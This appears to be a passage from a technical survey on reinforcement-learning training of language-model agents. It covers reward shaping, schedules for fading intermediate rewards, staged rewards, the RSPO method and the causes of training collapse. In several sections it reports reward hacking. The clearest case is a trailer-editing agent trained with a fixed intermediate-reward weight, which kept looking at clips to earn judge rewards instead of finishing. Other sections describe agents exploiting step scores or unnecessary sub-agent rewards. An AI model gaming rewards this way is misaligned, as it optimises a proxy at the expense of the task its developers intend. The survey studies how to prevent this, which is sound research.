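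A rollout that passes always earns more than one that fails, because the extra term is at most 0.25. However, a strategy that passes only occasionally can still earn less on average than another strategy. In the two-strategy model, a weight of 0.25 gives A 0.15 and the unpractised B 0.10, so the first updates still favour A until B succeeds 10% of the time. Hu and colleagues recognise that such reversals are possible for policies that act partly at random, but they accept the changed objective because it provides a signal from groups where every rollout fails.

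### Why the same best policy may still be out of reach

Correct shaping removes the trap in the two-strategy model by giving both strategies the same intermediate total, so B's 5% success rate beats A's zero from the first update. Training can still get trapped in strategy C, which starts with a higher success rate than B.

This follows from the expected return. Shaping subtracts the same constant from the return of every policy:

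$$J_{\text{shaped}}(\theta) = J(\theta) - \mathbb{E}[\Phi(s_1)]$$

The constant does not depend on the policy's parameters $\theta$, so the exact gradient is the same with and without shaping. Shaping therefore removes none of the final reward's local optima. The theorem about the best policy does not show whether training can reach that policy from a given starting point, and Wu and colleagues note the same limitation of their own condition.

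Shaping can still help by reducing noise in the gradient estimate. It changes the return-to-go at turn $k$ from $G_k$ to $G_k - \Phi(s_k)$, so the potential acts as a baseline. If a state's potential is close to the real chance of success from that state, this difference is close to the true advantage. A failure from the open shoe page then counts as −0.7, and a failure from an unpromising search as only −0.1.

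*Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent* (Wiewiora) proves a related result for algorithms that learn a value for each action in each state. A learner with shaping rewards makes the same updates as a learner without them whose value estimates start at the potential. Starting from a good potential gives the learner without shaping rewards a head start, while starting from a bad one gives it wrong estimates that it has to correct.

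The potential's size matters in practice for the same reason. Suppose success earns 1 and the state just before it has a potential of 1.2. The last step then earns $1 - 1.2 = -0.2$. The best policy is unchanged, because failing from that state would earn $-1.2$, but a learner that has not yet discovered this may avoid finishing. Müller and Kudenko therefore cap the potential at 0.9 in their simulated robot tasks. They also note that changing the potential during training does not affect the guarantee, so a developer can keep improving the potential.

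Other common adjustments do break the guarantee. A developer who removes the negative rewards because they seem discouraging recreates the reward that led the bicycle to go in circles. Normalising the shaping rewards separately at each turn can also stop them from cancelling out.

### Tests with search agents

In *TIPS*, Xie, Thomas and colleagues (2026) applied potential-based shaping to language-model agents that search Wikipedia before answering a question. The potential is the log probability that a teacher model assigns to any accepted answer, given everything the agent has found so far. The teacher is an earlier copy of the policy, which they refresh from time to time. Each turn's reward is the change in this potential times a constant $\alpha$, and the terminal potential is zero.

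Suppose the teacher initially gives the right answer a probability of 0.05, which is a potential of −3.00. A good search raises the probability to 0.80, a potential of −0.22, and receives a reward of $2.77\alpha$. The end of that rollout adds another $0.22\alpha$. A useless search receives nothing, but the end of its rollout adds $3.00\alpha$. Both rollouts therefore receive the same total intermediate reward, up to rounding.

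Xie and colleagues used PPO, which can give each turn of a rollout a different advantage. They also tested rule-based turn rewards like those of MT-GRPO, which aren't potential-based. The table shows the average share of exactly correct answers across seven question-answering benchmarks.

| Method | Qwen2.5-7B | Qwen2.5-3B |
|---|---|---|
| GRPO, final reward only | 28.5% | 30.9% |
| GRPO with rule-based turn rewards | 30.4% | 26.4% |
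| PPO, final reward only | 37.3% | 30.2% |
| PPO with rule-based turn rewards | 29.5% | 28.2% |
| PPO with TIPS | 41.7% | 33.6% |

Under PPO, the rule-based rewards lowered the average score at both model sizes, while TIPS raised it. With the larger model, TIPS helped most on questions that require several facts. The score rose from 32.9% to 43.0% on 2WikiMultihopQA, but only from 42.0% to 43.4% on Natural Questions, where one fact is usually enough. GRPO collapsed during training and PPO with the final reward alone gradually lost accuracy late in the run, but accuracy with TIPS held steady.

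TIPS probably helped because the teacher's probabilities supplied part of the baseline that PPO's value function learns slowly and imperfectly. Xie and colleagues instead attribute the improvement to better credit for individual turns. But they used no discount and had PPO credit each token with the full return to the end of the rollout, so the later rewards cancel the immediate gain from a good search. TIPS then only changes the baseline for each turn, which the value function could in principle have learned by itself.

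Wu and colleagues tested the guarantee more directly in their game of clues. They added a potential-based reward that changed the scores of individual turns but cancelled out over the rollout. The models trained with it stayed close to the best policy, while those trained on immediate progress did not. The game was small and had known rules, and they designed the potential to preserve the best actions exactly. The TIPS agents worked with real search results but could make at most four searches per question, far fewer than the dozens of turns in a long agent task.

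## Shifting from intermediate to final rewards during training

An intermediate reward that changes which policy scores highest can still be useful early in training, when the agent rarely finishes the task. The developer then has to stop optimising it before the agent learns to collect it for its own sake. There are three common ways to do this:

- Lower the intermediate-reward weight λ over time, usually to zero.
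- Switch rewards in stages, for example from partial credit to pass or fail.
- Train a separate copy of the policy on the intermediate reward and use it only to collect rollouts. The main policy then learns from those rollouts using the final reward.

### Too early and too late

In the two-strategy example, strategy B, the one that can finish the task, earns more than strategy A once B's success rate exceeds 0.4λ. Lowering λ from 0.5 to 0.1 cuts that threshold from 20% to 4%, so B earns more than A even at its initial success rate of 5%.

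This helps only if the agent still tries B, because training cannot reinforce behaviour that the policy no longer samples. But cutting λ too early brings back the dead groups. Without the intermediate reward, about two-thirds of groups of eight are dead when the success rate is 5%, compared with a tenth when it is 25%.

The effect of decaying λ also depends on where λ enters the calculation. If a developer adds the intermediate reward, multiplied by λ, to the final reward and then divides by the group's standard deviation, λ cancels in groups where every rollout fails. Apart from the effect of any small constant in the divisor, the intermediate reward keeps its full strength in these groups until λ reaches zero. If the developer normalises each reward separately and then multiplies the intermediate reward by λ, that reward's influence shrinks in proportion to λ.

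### Decay in film-trailer editing

Zhao and colleagues used the second arrangement in their film-trailer experiments. They built 797 tasks from 49 films and their released trailers, and kept 81 tasks from six of the films for testing. Depending on the task, the agent chooses shots, orders them, trims them, or finishes the sound and transitions of an edit whose pictures are already fixed. This last type, Fine Cut, takes the most turns.

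The final reward is a score between 0 and 1. A program scores the choice and order of shots by comparing the result with the released trailer. Gemini 3.1 Pro grades the finished edit for Fine Cut, and the score for trimming combines both methods. The intermediate reward comes from a different model, Gemini 3.8 Flash, which rates each turn three times as +1, 0 or −1. A turn earns +1 for new and relevant information, a verified correction, or an edit that clearly advances the task. Routine file operations earn 0, and errors or pointless repetition earn −1.

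Zhao and colleagues trained Qwen3.5-9B for 50 updates with the final reward alone, with λ fixed at 0.5, and with λ at 0.5 until update 20 and then falling to zero by update 30. Between those two updates, the weight at update $u$ was

$$\lambda_u = 0.5\left(1 - \frac{u-20}{10}\right)^3$$

The cubic curve removes most of the weight quickly, leaving 0.36 at update 21 and 0.06 at update 25. A straight line would leave 0.25 at update 25.

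| | Choosing shots | Ordering shots | Trimming shots | Fine Cut | All tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 0.657 | 0.303 | 0.205 | 0.152 | 0.284 |
| Final reward only | 0.821 | 0.500 | 0.356 | 0.201 | 0.413 |
| Fixed λ | 0.482 | about 0.46 | 0.276 | 0.239 | 0.334 |
| Decayed λ | 0.804 | 0.552 | 0.348 | 0.293 | 0.447 |

(The figure of 0.46 follows from the overall average and the other three scores.)

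Nearly 90% of decay's overall lead over the final reward comes from Fine Cut. On the other three types, decay averaged 0.568 and the final reward 0.559. The ratings of individual turns may explain the difference. When the untrained model attempted Fine Cut, the judge rated 17% of its turns good and 36% bad, compared with 43% to 55% good and only 9% to 12% bad in the other types. A final reward pushes all the turns of a rollout in the same direction, which does more harm when good and bad turns are thoroughly mixed.

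### Behaviour under a fixed weight

With λ fixed, the agent learned to gather evidence without finishing.

| Average on test tasks | Final reward only | Fixed λ | Decayed λ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Turns per rollout | 45.1 | 82.4 | 56.9 |
| Tool calls per rollout | 52.2 | 165.8 | 99.5 |
| Images viewed per rollout | 84.2 | 143.6 | 129.8 |
| Characters of reasoning per turn | 618 | 761 | 1,035 |
| Turns with a phrase such as "let me recheck" | 19.0% | 24.8% | 36.0% |
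| Rollouts stopped by a limit | 0.3% | 44.1% | 6.2% |

An agent that reaches the limit before writing its answer gets a final reward of zero. When choosing shots, the fixed-λ agent took twice as many turns as the agent trained on the final reward alone. It scored 0.482, barely above the 0.478 an agent would get by selecting every available shot.

The judge's rules may have contributed to this. Looking at another clip can reveal something new and earn +1, while saving the answer may count as a routine file operation and earn 0. The algorithm compares rollouts at the same turn number, so at turn 40 a rollout that keeps looking could get a higher intermediate advantage than one that finishes. The average intermediate reward kept rising, while the final reward fell after update 30. Over the last ten updates, the final reward on training tasks averaged 0.257 with fixed λ, 0.356 with the final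 reward alone and 0.394 with decay.

The agent kept some of the habits that the judge had encouraged. Twenty updates after λ had decayed to zero, it still viewed about 50% more images than an agent trained on the final reward alone, and it used self-correcting phrases almost twice as often. These habits probably helped on Fine Cut, but Zhao and colleagues counted the phrases without checking whether the corrections were right.

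They chose the decay window after seeing the fixed-λ run go wrong, so the result shows what a well-timed decay can achieve. A developer who has to choose the window in advance may do worse. Each version's score averages four attempts per test task, but all of those attempts come from one model trained with a single random seed, so the variation between training runs is unknown.

### Other decay schedules

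A schedule can also start with λ at zero. *From Connectivity to Rewards* (2026) describes a method that learns its intermediate reward from a graph of which situations lead to which others. Early in training, the graph covers only a small part of the environment, so the method updates the graph without using it to train the policy. It then raises λ steadily from 0 to 1, holds it there, and finally lowers it back to 0. The final decrease is necessary because the intermediate reward is not potential-based and therefore changes which policy is best. A slow start makes sense for any scorer that learns alongside the agent, since the policy would otherwise learn from the scorer's least reliable scores.

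At least one large developer has also phased out auxiliary rewards. According to the survey *Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems through Orchestration Traces* (2026), the Kimi K2.5 model learned to divide work among sub-agents with the help of two extra rewards, one for finishing faster than a single agent and one for every sub-agent completing its part. Both fell to zero during training. They initially encouraged the model to delegate, but if they had remained, it could have earned them by starting unnecessary sub-agents. The developers have not published enough detail to show how much phasing out the rewards helped.

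The shape of the schedule may matter too. *From Sufficiency to Reflection* (2025), a study of search agents, compares its own schedule with fixed weights, a linear decay and a fast decay. Its schedule was best or second best on every dataset. Linear decay was worst, with an average loss of 2.35 points in exactly correct answers, which the paper takes as a sign that the auxiliary rewards faded too early. But the fast decay did better than the linear one. If it removed the rewards sooner, as its name suggests, early fading can't be the whole explanation.

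*Self-Credit* (2026) multiplies each turn's advantage by a weight, with a penalty for searches that keep failing. The penalty starts strong, to stop the agent from repeating useless searches, and decays later to let it explore more.

### Staged rewards in TravelPlanner

With staged rewards, the developer changes what the reward measures at set points in training. Wu and colleagues tested this on the trip-planning benchmark with three sizes of Qwen2.5, each of which had already learned from worked examples. Their most detailed reward is the sum of five parts:

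- the share of common-sense rules that the plan meets;
- the share of the traveller's own demands that it meets;
- 1 if it meets all the common-sense rules;
- 1 if it meets all the traveller's demands;
- 1 if it meets everything.

A second reward keeps only the last three parts, and a third keeps only the last one, so a plan either passes or fails. A plan that meets seven of the eight common-sense rules and every demand earns 2.875 under the first reward, 1 under the second and 0 under the third. The staged version goes through the 1,000 training tasks five times, using the first reward for two rounds, the second for the next two and the third for the last. Each round takes about 31 updates.

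The experiment tests whether partial credit at the end of a task should be replaced by a strict requirement. It doesn't test rewards for individual turns, because all of these are final rewards, either graded or pass-or-fail.

| Model size (parameters) | Sum of five parts | Last three parts | Pass or fail | Staged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 billion | 33.1% | 30.1% | 33.8% | **34.9%** |
| 3 billion | 47.0% | 48.2% | 46.6% | **49.9%** |
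| 7 billion | **62.8%** | 58.9% | 60.9% | 57.0% |

Wu and colleagues conclude that smaller models need staged guidance while larger ones can use the detailed reward throughout, but the differences between rewards are small. The staged reward led the next best by 1.1 points at 1.5 billion parameters and 1.7 points at 3 billion, and the summed reward led the pass-or-fail reward by 1.9 points at 7 billion. With 1,000 test tasks, the margin of error for a difference between two models is roughly 4 points if their errors are independent, and somewhat smaller if both tend to fail on the same tasks.

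That margin covers only the uncertainty from the choice of test tasks. Wu and colleagues report no repeated training runs with different seeds, so variation between runs adds further uncertainty. The staged reward's 5.8-point deficit at 7 billion parameters is too large for the choice of test tasks alone to explain, but it comes from only one run of each design.

They also tested the trained models on seven sets of general-knowledge questions, with a Wikipedia search as the only tool.

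| Model size (parameters) | Before reinforcement learning | Sum of five parts | Last three parts | Pass or fail | Staged |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 billion | 11.5% | 24.3% | 25.6% | 21.8% | 16.9% |
| 3 billion | 30.7% | 31.6% | 34.2% | 31.6% | 35.0% |
| 7 billion | 41.9% | 36.7% | 42.9% | 38.7% | 41.1% |

The reward that worked best for the largest model on travel planning cut its accuracy on these questions by 5.2 points. Wu and colleagues think this reward was too dense and fitted the model too closely to travel plans. Density can't be the only cause, because the pass-or-fail reward, the least dense of the four, also lowered accuracy, by 3.2 points. The staged reward gave the best result on these questions at 3 billion parameters and the worst at 1.5 billion. A developer who wants an agent to keep its other abilities should therefore measure them.

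### Staged rewards over five seeds

Wu and colleagues took the staged design from *Planner-R1*, in which Zhu, Jiang and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen3 models with 8 and 32 billion parameters on 180 travel requests for 500 steps. The reward in *Planner-R1* has the same five parts but is zero if the plan is in the wrong format. The stages changed at preset steps, after 100 and 400 for the smaller model and after 50 and 400 for the larger one. Zhu, Jiang and colleagues repeated every comparison with five random seeds and found no significant benefit from staging at either size.

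Partial credit made a large difference for the smaller model. It passed 39.9% of test tasks on average when the reward was the sum of five parts. Three of its five runs collapsed when the reward included only the last three parts, and all five collapsed when the reward was pass or fail. The 32-billion-parameter model passed at least 42% of test tasks with every reward design. Its highest average, 47%, came from staging, but the lead was within the variation between seeds.

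Different starting points probably explain why the results for small models seem to conflict. In Wu and colleagues' experiment, even a 1.5-billion-parameter model learned from a pass-or-fail reward, but it already succeeded on 6.9% of tasks before training. The untrained 8-billion-parameter model in Zhu and colleagues' experiment did not produce a single valid plan. When no attempt passes, a pass-or-fail reward gives every attempt in a group the same score, which provides no training signal.

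Zhu and colleagues also continued training using only the reward that sums five parts, without the later stages. The 8-billion-parameter model reached 56.4% after 3,000 steps, and the 32-billion-parameter model reached 56.9% after 2,000. Keeping partial credit to the end therefore did no obvious harm. Zhu and colleagues defend their design by noting that a plan that meets every requirement earns the maximum under all three rewards, so a policy that always passes is best under each of them.

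The argument is weaker for agents that cannot yet pass reliably. Suppose one strategy always meets seven of the eight common-sense rules and four of five demands. Another meets every rule and demand 30% of the time and otherwise produces a plan in the wrong format, which scores zero. The sum of five parts gives the first strategy an average reward of 1.675 and the second 1.5, while pass or fail gives them 0 and 0.3. Switching to pass or fail would therefore favor the second strategy instead of the first. The switch matters most when the agent has become good at nearly correct plans and success requires taking more risks.

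### Collecting rollouts with a copy

Liu and colleagues keep the intermediate reward out of the main policy's training altogether. Their method, RSPO, repeats this loop:

1. Make a copy of the current policy.
2. Train the copy for three updates on learned step scores.
3. Let the copy attempt 28 tasks, with eight rollouts each. Replace the step scores of these rollouts with their final rewards and store them.
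4. Train the original policy for three updates on final rewards only. In each update, seven-eighths of the rollouts are fresh ones from the original policy, and one-eighth are stored ones from the copy, chosen for their high final rewards.
5. Delete the copy and the stored rollouts, and start again from the updated policy.

The step scores influence which behaviour the main policy is trained on but are never part of its reward. If the copy learns a trick that raises its step scores without helping the task, the stored rollouts that use it get low final rewards and are unlikely to be replayed. Each copy also lasts for only three updates, so it has little time to drift.

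Replaying another policy's rollouts requires a change to clipping. If the copy gave a token a probability of 0.2 and the main policy gives it 0.3, the importance ratio is already 1.5 before the update begins. Clipping to the usual range of 0.8 to 1.2 would then stop the update from making the token more likely. RSPO centres the range on the starting ratio, which gives 1.3 to 1.7.

Liu and colleagues added RSPO to three algorithms and ran every version with three seeds. The table gives each success rate followed by its standard deviation over seeds.

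| Model and algorithm | ALFWorld without RSPO | ALFWorld with RSPO | WebShop without RSPO | WebShop with RSPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5B, GRPO | 69.0 ± 7.1% | 74.7 ± 1.2% | 65.1 ± 5.9% | 70.6 ± 4.3% |
| 1.5B, GiGPO | 88.8 ± 1.6% | 90.4 ± 1.2% | 67.4 ± 7.8% | 75.3 ± 3.9% |
| 1.5B, PPO | 68.0 ± 7.5% | 76.6 ± 2.8% | 57.3 ± 4.6% | 69.3 ± 6.6% |
| 7B, GRPO | 78.4 ± 3.7% | 80.2 ± 1.8% | 68.5 ± 6.3% | 75.0 ± 1.6% |
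| 7B, GiGPO | 92.4 ± 1.2% | 95.3 ± 0.8% | 75.3 ± 3.0% | 77.3 ± 3.1% |
| 7B, PPO | 80.7 ± 3.7% | 83.1 ± 3.2% | 70.6 ± 3.3% | 74.0 ± 4.4% |

RSPO did better in all 12 comparisons, which is hard to explain by chance. The size of any single gain is much less certain, because with three seeds only two gains are more than twice their standard error (PPO on WebShop with the smaller model and GiGPO on ALFWorld with the larger one). The gains were generally smaller at 7 billion parameters. Liu and colleagues suggest that a stronger model already finds a variety of successful routes and so has less to learn from the copy.

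RSPO also uses more compute than the tables suggest. The experiments matched the number of updates to the main policy and the amount of data in each, but not the rollouts used for the copy. Three GRPO updates need 384 rollouts, while one RSPO loop needs 896: 336 to train the copy, 224 to fill the store and 336 fresh ones for the main policy.

### Which parts of RSPO matter

The ablations help separate the effect of the step scores from the effect of the extra rollouts. All used GRPO with the 1.5-billion-parameter model on WebShop.

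| Version | Success rate |
|---|---|
| GRPO without stored rollouts | 65.1 ± 5.9% |
| RSPO | 70.6 ± 4.3% |
| Copy trained on final rewards instead of step scores | 64.1 ± 4.7% |
| Stored rollouts from the main policy's own past | 57.0 ± 4.7% |
| Stored rollouts chosen from groups with varied rewards | 63.0 ± 3.3% |
| Stored rollouts chosen at random | 12.8 ± 6.1% |

The version whose copy trained on final rewards used as many rollouts as RSPO but did no better than plain GRPO, so more rollouts alone don't explain the gain. The step scores seem to have led the copy to useful behaviour that the main policy would otherwise have missed, although the 6.5-point difference is again less than twice its standard error.

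Random selection worked very badly. Most of the copy's early rollouts failed, and Liu and colleagues think learning from many failures produced by a different policy destabilised training.

Further runs varied the settings one at a time. In these runs, GRPO reached 61.7% and standard RSPO reached 66.4%. Replaying one part in sixteen gave 67.2%, but replaying one part in four gave 54.7%. Training the copy for a single update gave 65.6%, while five or ten updates gave 61.7%, the same as GRPO. A developer using RSPO therefore still has to decide how long to train each copy on the step scores. With longer training, the copy probably starts to exploit those scores, as the agent trained on step scores alone did.

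RSPO tolerated some noise in the step scores, which range from −1 to 1. Success was 64.1% when the added noise had a standard deviation of 0.1. At 0.3 it was 60.9%, so the benefit had gone but training had not collapsed. All these figures are multiples of 1/128, which suggests each comes from 128 test attempts. The gap between standard RSPO and GRPO would then be six attempts, so the best settings are only roughly known.

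### What should trigger the shift

Zhao, Wu, Zhu and their colleagues all changed the reward after a fixed number of updates or passes through the data. A fixed schedule is easy to implement and reproduce. But the right time for the change depends on the task, the model and the learning rate, so a schedule that suits one training run may be wrong for the next.

A success rate is closer to what the developer cares about. *LaGEA* (2025) uses one to train simulated robot arms, with a vision-language model as the source of the intermediate reward. The reward at each step is

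$$r_t = r_t^{\text{task}} + m_t\,\rho_t\,\tilde r_t$$

where $\tilde r_t$ is the intermediate reward, $m_t$ is 1 when the task reward is negative and 0 otherwise, and $\rho_t$ is the weight. The weight depends on a running average of success and on recent progress towards the goal, and it shrinks as both improve. The robot therefore gets guidance only while it is failing, and less of it as it becomes competent.

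Raising the intermediate reward's weight, λ, when success falls and lowering it when success rises can make reward hacking worse. In the fixed-λ editing run, the final reward fell because the agent was pursuing the intermediate one. Adjusting λ by success would have raised it when it needed to be lowered. Allowing λ only to decrease would prevent this.

*Rationale-Guided Policy Optimization* (2026) also uses success as a trigger, but it fades hints instead of rewards. For each problem, the policy makes $K$ attempts without help and, if needed, $K_g$ more with a hint. If an attempt without help succeeds with probability $p$ and one with a hint with probability $s$, the chance of at least one success is

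$$1-(1-p)^K(1-s)^{K_g}$$

compared with $1-(1-p)^{K+K_g}$ when all the attempts are unaided. With $p$ = 1%, $s$ = 20% and four attempts of each kind, hints raise this chance from 8% to 61%. With $p$ = 30% and $s$ = 50%, they raise it only from 94% to 98%. The method gives weaker hints as unaided success becomes more likely. The same reasoning suggests a test for intermediate rewards. A developer could periodically continue training from one checkpoint both with and without them, and drop them once they no longer improve final success.

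A third possible trigger is a widening gap between the two rewards, like the one in the editing run with fixed λ and in Liu and colleagues' run on step scores alone. The gap is a direct sign of the problem the developer wants to avoid, but it appears late. The editing agent's final reward fell only after update 30, ten updates after the point where the successful decay began.

Noise delays detection further. With 128 independent pass-or-fail rollouts per update and a success rate of 40%, each measurement has a standard error of 4.3 points, so a 5-point fall from one update to the next could easily be noise. Averaging over five updates reduces the error to 1.9 points but means waiting for more results. A developer who relies on the gap should therefore keep earlier checkpoints, so they can resume training from before the decline with a lower λ.

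Another approach avoids having to choose when to shift. *Priority-Preserving Advantage Aggregation for Multi-Reward Policy Optimization* (2026) treats one reward as primary throughout training, keeping auxiliary signals that agree with it and smoothly limiting those that conflict. The paper reports better results on the primary objective in mathematics, tool use and multimodal safety, with both GRPO and PPO. On long tasks, though, no method can use the final reward to detect conflicting intermediate signals when every rollout in a group fails.

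## Learning rate, stale data and collapse

Balancing rewards well does not keep training stable if each update changes the policy too much, or if the rollouts come from an outdated version of the policy. Agent training is especially prone to both problems because its rollouts are slow and compute-intensive.

### What sets the size of an update

Under plain gradient ascent, larger advantages increase the size of the update, just as a higher learning rate η does. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) therefore warns that very large advantages can make updates too large and tiny advantages can make updates vanish.

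Most language-model training uses the optimiser Adam or its variant AdamW, which largely removes this dependence. For each parameter, Adam keeps a running average of the gradient, $m$, and of its square, $v$. It then moves the parameter by

$$\Delta\theta = \eta\,\frac{m}{\sqrt{v}+\delta}$$

where $\delta$ is a tiny constant that prevents division by zero. If every advantage is ten times larger throughout training, $m$ and $\sqrt{v}$ both grow tenfold and the step stays the same.

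*Ratio-Free Policy Optimization* (Xie, Boluki and colleagues, 2026) tested this with two runs that differed only in a constant factor in the loss. The typical gradient was 7.6 times larger in one run than in the other, but the two runs' scores on a programming benchmark differed by only 0.013 on average. The cancellation is not exact, because $\delta$ matters when gradients are tiny, and many developers also cap the overall size of the gradient before Adam uses it.

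Adam also adapts slowly. At common settings, $m$ mostly reflects the last ten or so gradients and $v$ the last thousand. If a steady gradient suddenly grows tenfold because the developer switched to a larger-scale reward without normalising it, the steps are about five times their usual size after 20 updates and still more than twice their usual size after 200.

The number of updates per batch also affects how far the policy moves. Xie and colleagues generated 16 rollouts for each of 256 programming problems. They made one update from the whole batch, or split it into smaller portions and made 8 or 32 updates. With a learning rate of $10^{-6}$, GRPO ended with a score of 0.67 with one update, 0.38 with 8 and 0.24 with 32. The untrained model scored 0.41, so training with 8 or 32 updates made it worse.

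The noisier gradients from smaller portions can't alone explain this fall, because a modified objective without the importance ratio still reached 0.67 with 32 updates per batch. The policy that generated the batch also becomes more outdated with each update, and GRPO performed badly on the later, staler portions.

### When two rewards share one step

Changing the relative scale of two rewards can change Adam's update, even though scaling both equally does not. Suppose the final reward pushes a parameter up with a steady gradient of 0.3, and the intermediate reward pushes it down with 0.2. The sum is +0.1, so Adam raises the parameter by η. Doubling both rewards makes the sum +0.2, but the step is still +η. Doubling only the intermediate reward makes the sum −0.1, so Adam lowers the parameter by η.

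Even when two rewards push the parameters in the same direction, giving one more weight shrinks the other's contribution, because the step has a roughly fixed size, set by the learning rate η. If each reward contributes a gradient of 0.1, each accounts for half of η. Raising the intermediate-reward weight λ from 1 to 3 cuts the final reward's contribution to a quarter of η. Doubling the learning rate restores that contribution, but the intermediate reward then contributes 1.5 times the original η, three times its initial contribution. A developer who changes the normalisation or weighting of the rewards therefore needs to check the learning rate again.

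Tasks compete in the same way. Wu, Samanta and colleagues (2025), in *Imbalanced Gradients in RL Post-Training of Multi-Task LLMs*, used GRPO to train models on several tasks at once, sampling each task equally often. The squared gradient for simple arithmetic was up to 33 times larger than for harder mathematics. The gradient itself was therefore up to $\sqrt{33} \approx 5.7$ times larger, as if arithmetic had a learning rate that much higher. Wu and colleagues argue that a developer would have to lower the overall learning rate to keep training on such a task stable, and that the model would then learn too little from the other tasks.

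The larger gradients did not mean there was more to learn. Arithmetic improved the least in the second half of training. When Wu and colleagues sampled tasks in proportion to their gradients, a 7-billion-parameter model's average score on the mathematics tasks fell from 69.7% to 66.0%.

GRPO had already normalised the advantages in these runs, but advantages of the same size still produced very different gradients on different tasks. Normalising intermediate and final rewards separately may therefore leave them with unequal influence. A developer can check this by computing the gradient from each reward separately on a few batches.

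### How agent data become stale

An agent that repairs software may inspect files, run commands and read test results over dozens of turns, and some attempts take far longer than others. *WAR* (2026) describes how, in synchronous training, the next update cannot start until the slowest rollout finishes, which leaves many machines idle. In an example from *Pacemaker* (2026), one slow rollout in a group of eight delayed the seven finished ones by a factor of 3.2.

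Asynchronous training avoids the wait by having some machines generate rollouts continuously while others update the policy with whichever rollouts have finished. The *LongCat-Flash-Thinking-2601 Technical Report* (2026) describes such a system for training agents. The system queues rollouts from different versions of the model as soon as each one is complete.

Rollouts become stale when the policy is updated while they are still running. If an update takes two minutes and a rollout takes 30, the policy has had 15 updates by the time the rollout finishes. The rollout may become even staler while it waits in the queue. *Where Does Staleness Accumulate?* (2026) measures these two delays separately and finds that allowing more staleness slows early learning.

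The generating policy may also receive new weights partway through a rollout, so early turns come from an older policy than late ones. The *Solar Open 2 Technical Report* (2026) describes this problem. The developers exclude only the overly stale tokens from the update, because discarding every rollout that contains them would waste the compute spent on long attempts. Short rollouts also finish first, which could teach the policy a false link between length and reward, so the developers generate several batches' worth of rollouts before the first update.

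### Staleness multiplied by learning rate

Staleness is measured in policy updates, but the harm from stale data depends on how far those updates have moved the policy. Song, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Laws for Collapse in Asynchronous GRPO*, therefore varied both staleness and learning rate. They trained Llama models with 1 and 3 billion parameters on 7,500 mathematics problems, with a reward of 1 for a correct answer and 0 otherwise. Each attempt was a single response, so these were not agent tasks.

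The copy of the policy that generated responses received new weights every $S$ updates, so its data were 0 to $S-1$ updates old. The learning rate stayed constant, and GRPO's usual clipping was the only protection against stale data. The table shows how many updates each run lasted before its reward collapsed. The results were the same for both model sizes.

| Updates between refreshes ($S$) | η = 10⁻⁶ | η = 5 × 10⁻⁷ | η = 2 × 10⁻⁷ | η = 10⁻⁷ |
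|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 32 | 64 | Stable | Stable |
| 16 | 32 | 64 | 160 | Stable |
| 32 | 32 | 64 | 160 | 320 |

Every run with $S\eta$ of at least $3.2 \times 10^{-6}$ collapsed, and every run at or below $1.6 \times 10^{-6}$ was stable. A further run of the 3-billion-parameter model with $S = 32$ and a learning rate of $8 \times 10^{-8}$ gave a product of $2.56 \times 10^{-6}$ and remained stable for about 1,400 updates. Among the runs that collapsed, the time to collapse was inversely proportional to the learning rate and did not depend on $S$:

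$$t_{\text{collapse}} \approx \frac{3.2\times10^{-5}}{\eta}$$

Suppose a developer refreshes the generating policy every 20 updates and uses a learning rate of $4 \times 10^{-7}$. The product of these two numbers is $8 \times 10^{-6}$, well above the boundary, and the formula predicts collapse after 80 updates. Halving the learning rate gives $4 \times 10^{-6}$, which is still too high. The predicted collapse moves to update 160, so a 100-update trial would look healthy. At a learning rate of $1.2 \times 10^{-7}$, the product is $2.4 \times 10^{-6}$ and the run should be stable.

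Song and colleagues explain both results by the distance the policy travels. Adam's steps are roughly proportional to η, so $S\eta$ measures how far the policy can move between refreshes. When $S\eta$ exceeds some threshold, errors from stale data reinforce the policy's recent movement, so the policy keeps drifting in the same direction. Training collapses once the policy has drifted a certain total distance, which takes twice as many updates when each step is half as long. The explanation fits the results, but they did not measure the drift directly.

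The formula is also less precise than it looks, because collapse times were measured only to the nearest refresh. At $S = 32$ and the highest learning rate, for example, the first refreshed policy had already failed. Three random seeds gave identical collapse times at $S = 32$, but most other settings were run only once.

The constants will differ in other set-ups. An 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 model, trained on different mathematics problems with $S = 16$, lasted twice as long at each learning rate that led to collapse. *GAC* (2026) found that collapse came earlier with staler data. Its 1.7-billion-parameter model, trained on mathematics problems, collapsed at around update 220 with a staleness of 8, 150 with 16 and 130 with 32. This is consistent with Song and colleagues' theory, in which the timing is independent of staleness only when the feedback from stale data is strong.

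There is less evidence from agent tasks. *An Architecture for Long-Horizon Agents* (2026) reports that an autonomous research agent reproduced an earlier finding on such tasks that training collapsed beyond a certain staleness at two model sizes. A correction based on the importance ratio kept training stable. This supports a staleness threshold for agents, but not Song and colleagues' formula for where it lies.

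### Six attempts to train a coding agent

*Practical Lessons from Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (Verma, 2026) describes repeated failures in training a 14-billion-parameter Qwen3 model to fix real software faults using command-line tools. There were about 280 training tasks. In the first run, SW1, the model received a reward of 1 if the tests passed and 0 otherwise.

Verma tracked entropy, which measures how evenly the policy spreads probability over possible next tokens. When entropy is near zero, the policy produces almost the same text every time.

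| Run | Main changes | Result |
|---|---|---|
| SW1 | Plain GRPO with a learning rate of 10⁻⁵ | Entropy fell from 0.42 to 0.03 in about 30 steps, and outputs shrank to about four tokens |
| SW2 | Clipping designed to preserve entropy, and a small penalty for drifting from the original model | Training survived, with oscillating entropy |
| SW3 | Stronger versions of both, and a different learning rate | Entropy was stable, but the reward fell |
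| SW4 | A different way of averaging the loss, and rewards for signs of activity | The first steady reward signal, followed by overfitting |
| SW5 | A larger set of 280 to 300 tasks, and a constant learning rate | Collapse at steps 18 to 22 |
| SW6 | A lower learning rate with cosine decay, stronger clipping and drift penalty, and at most ten turns | Stable to step 146, but without learning to fix more faults |

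Sparse success may have made SW1's high learning rate more dangerous. Dead groups have no gradient in GRPO, so the rare groups with a success must have driven most of the change. Adam amplifies these rare gradients. If only one batch in ten has a gradient, $\sqrt{v}$ settles at about a third of that gradient's size, and each batch with a gradient moves the policy about three times as far as it would if every batch had one. Verma's later runs with the 14-billion-parameter model used learning rates of $5 \times 10^{-7}$ to $10^{-6}$, 10 to 20 times lower than SW1's.

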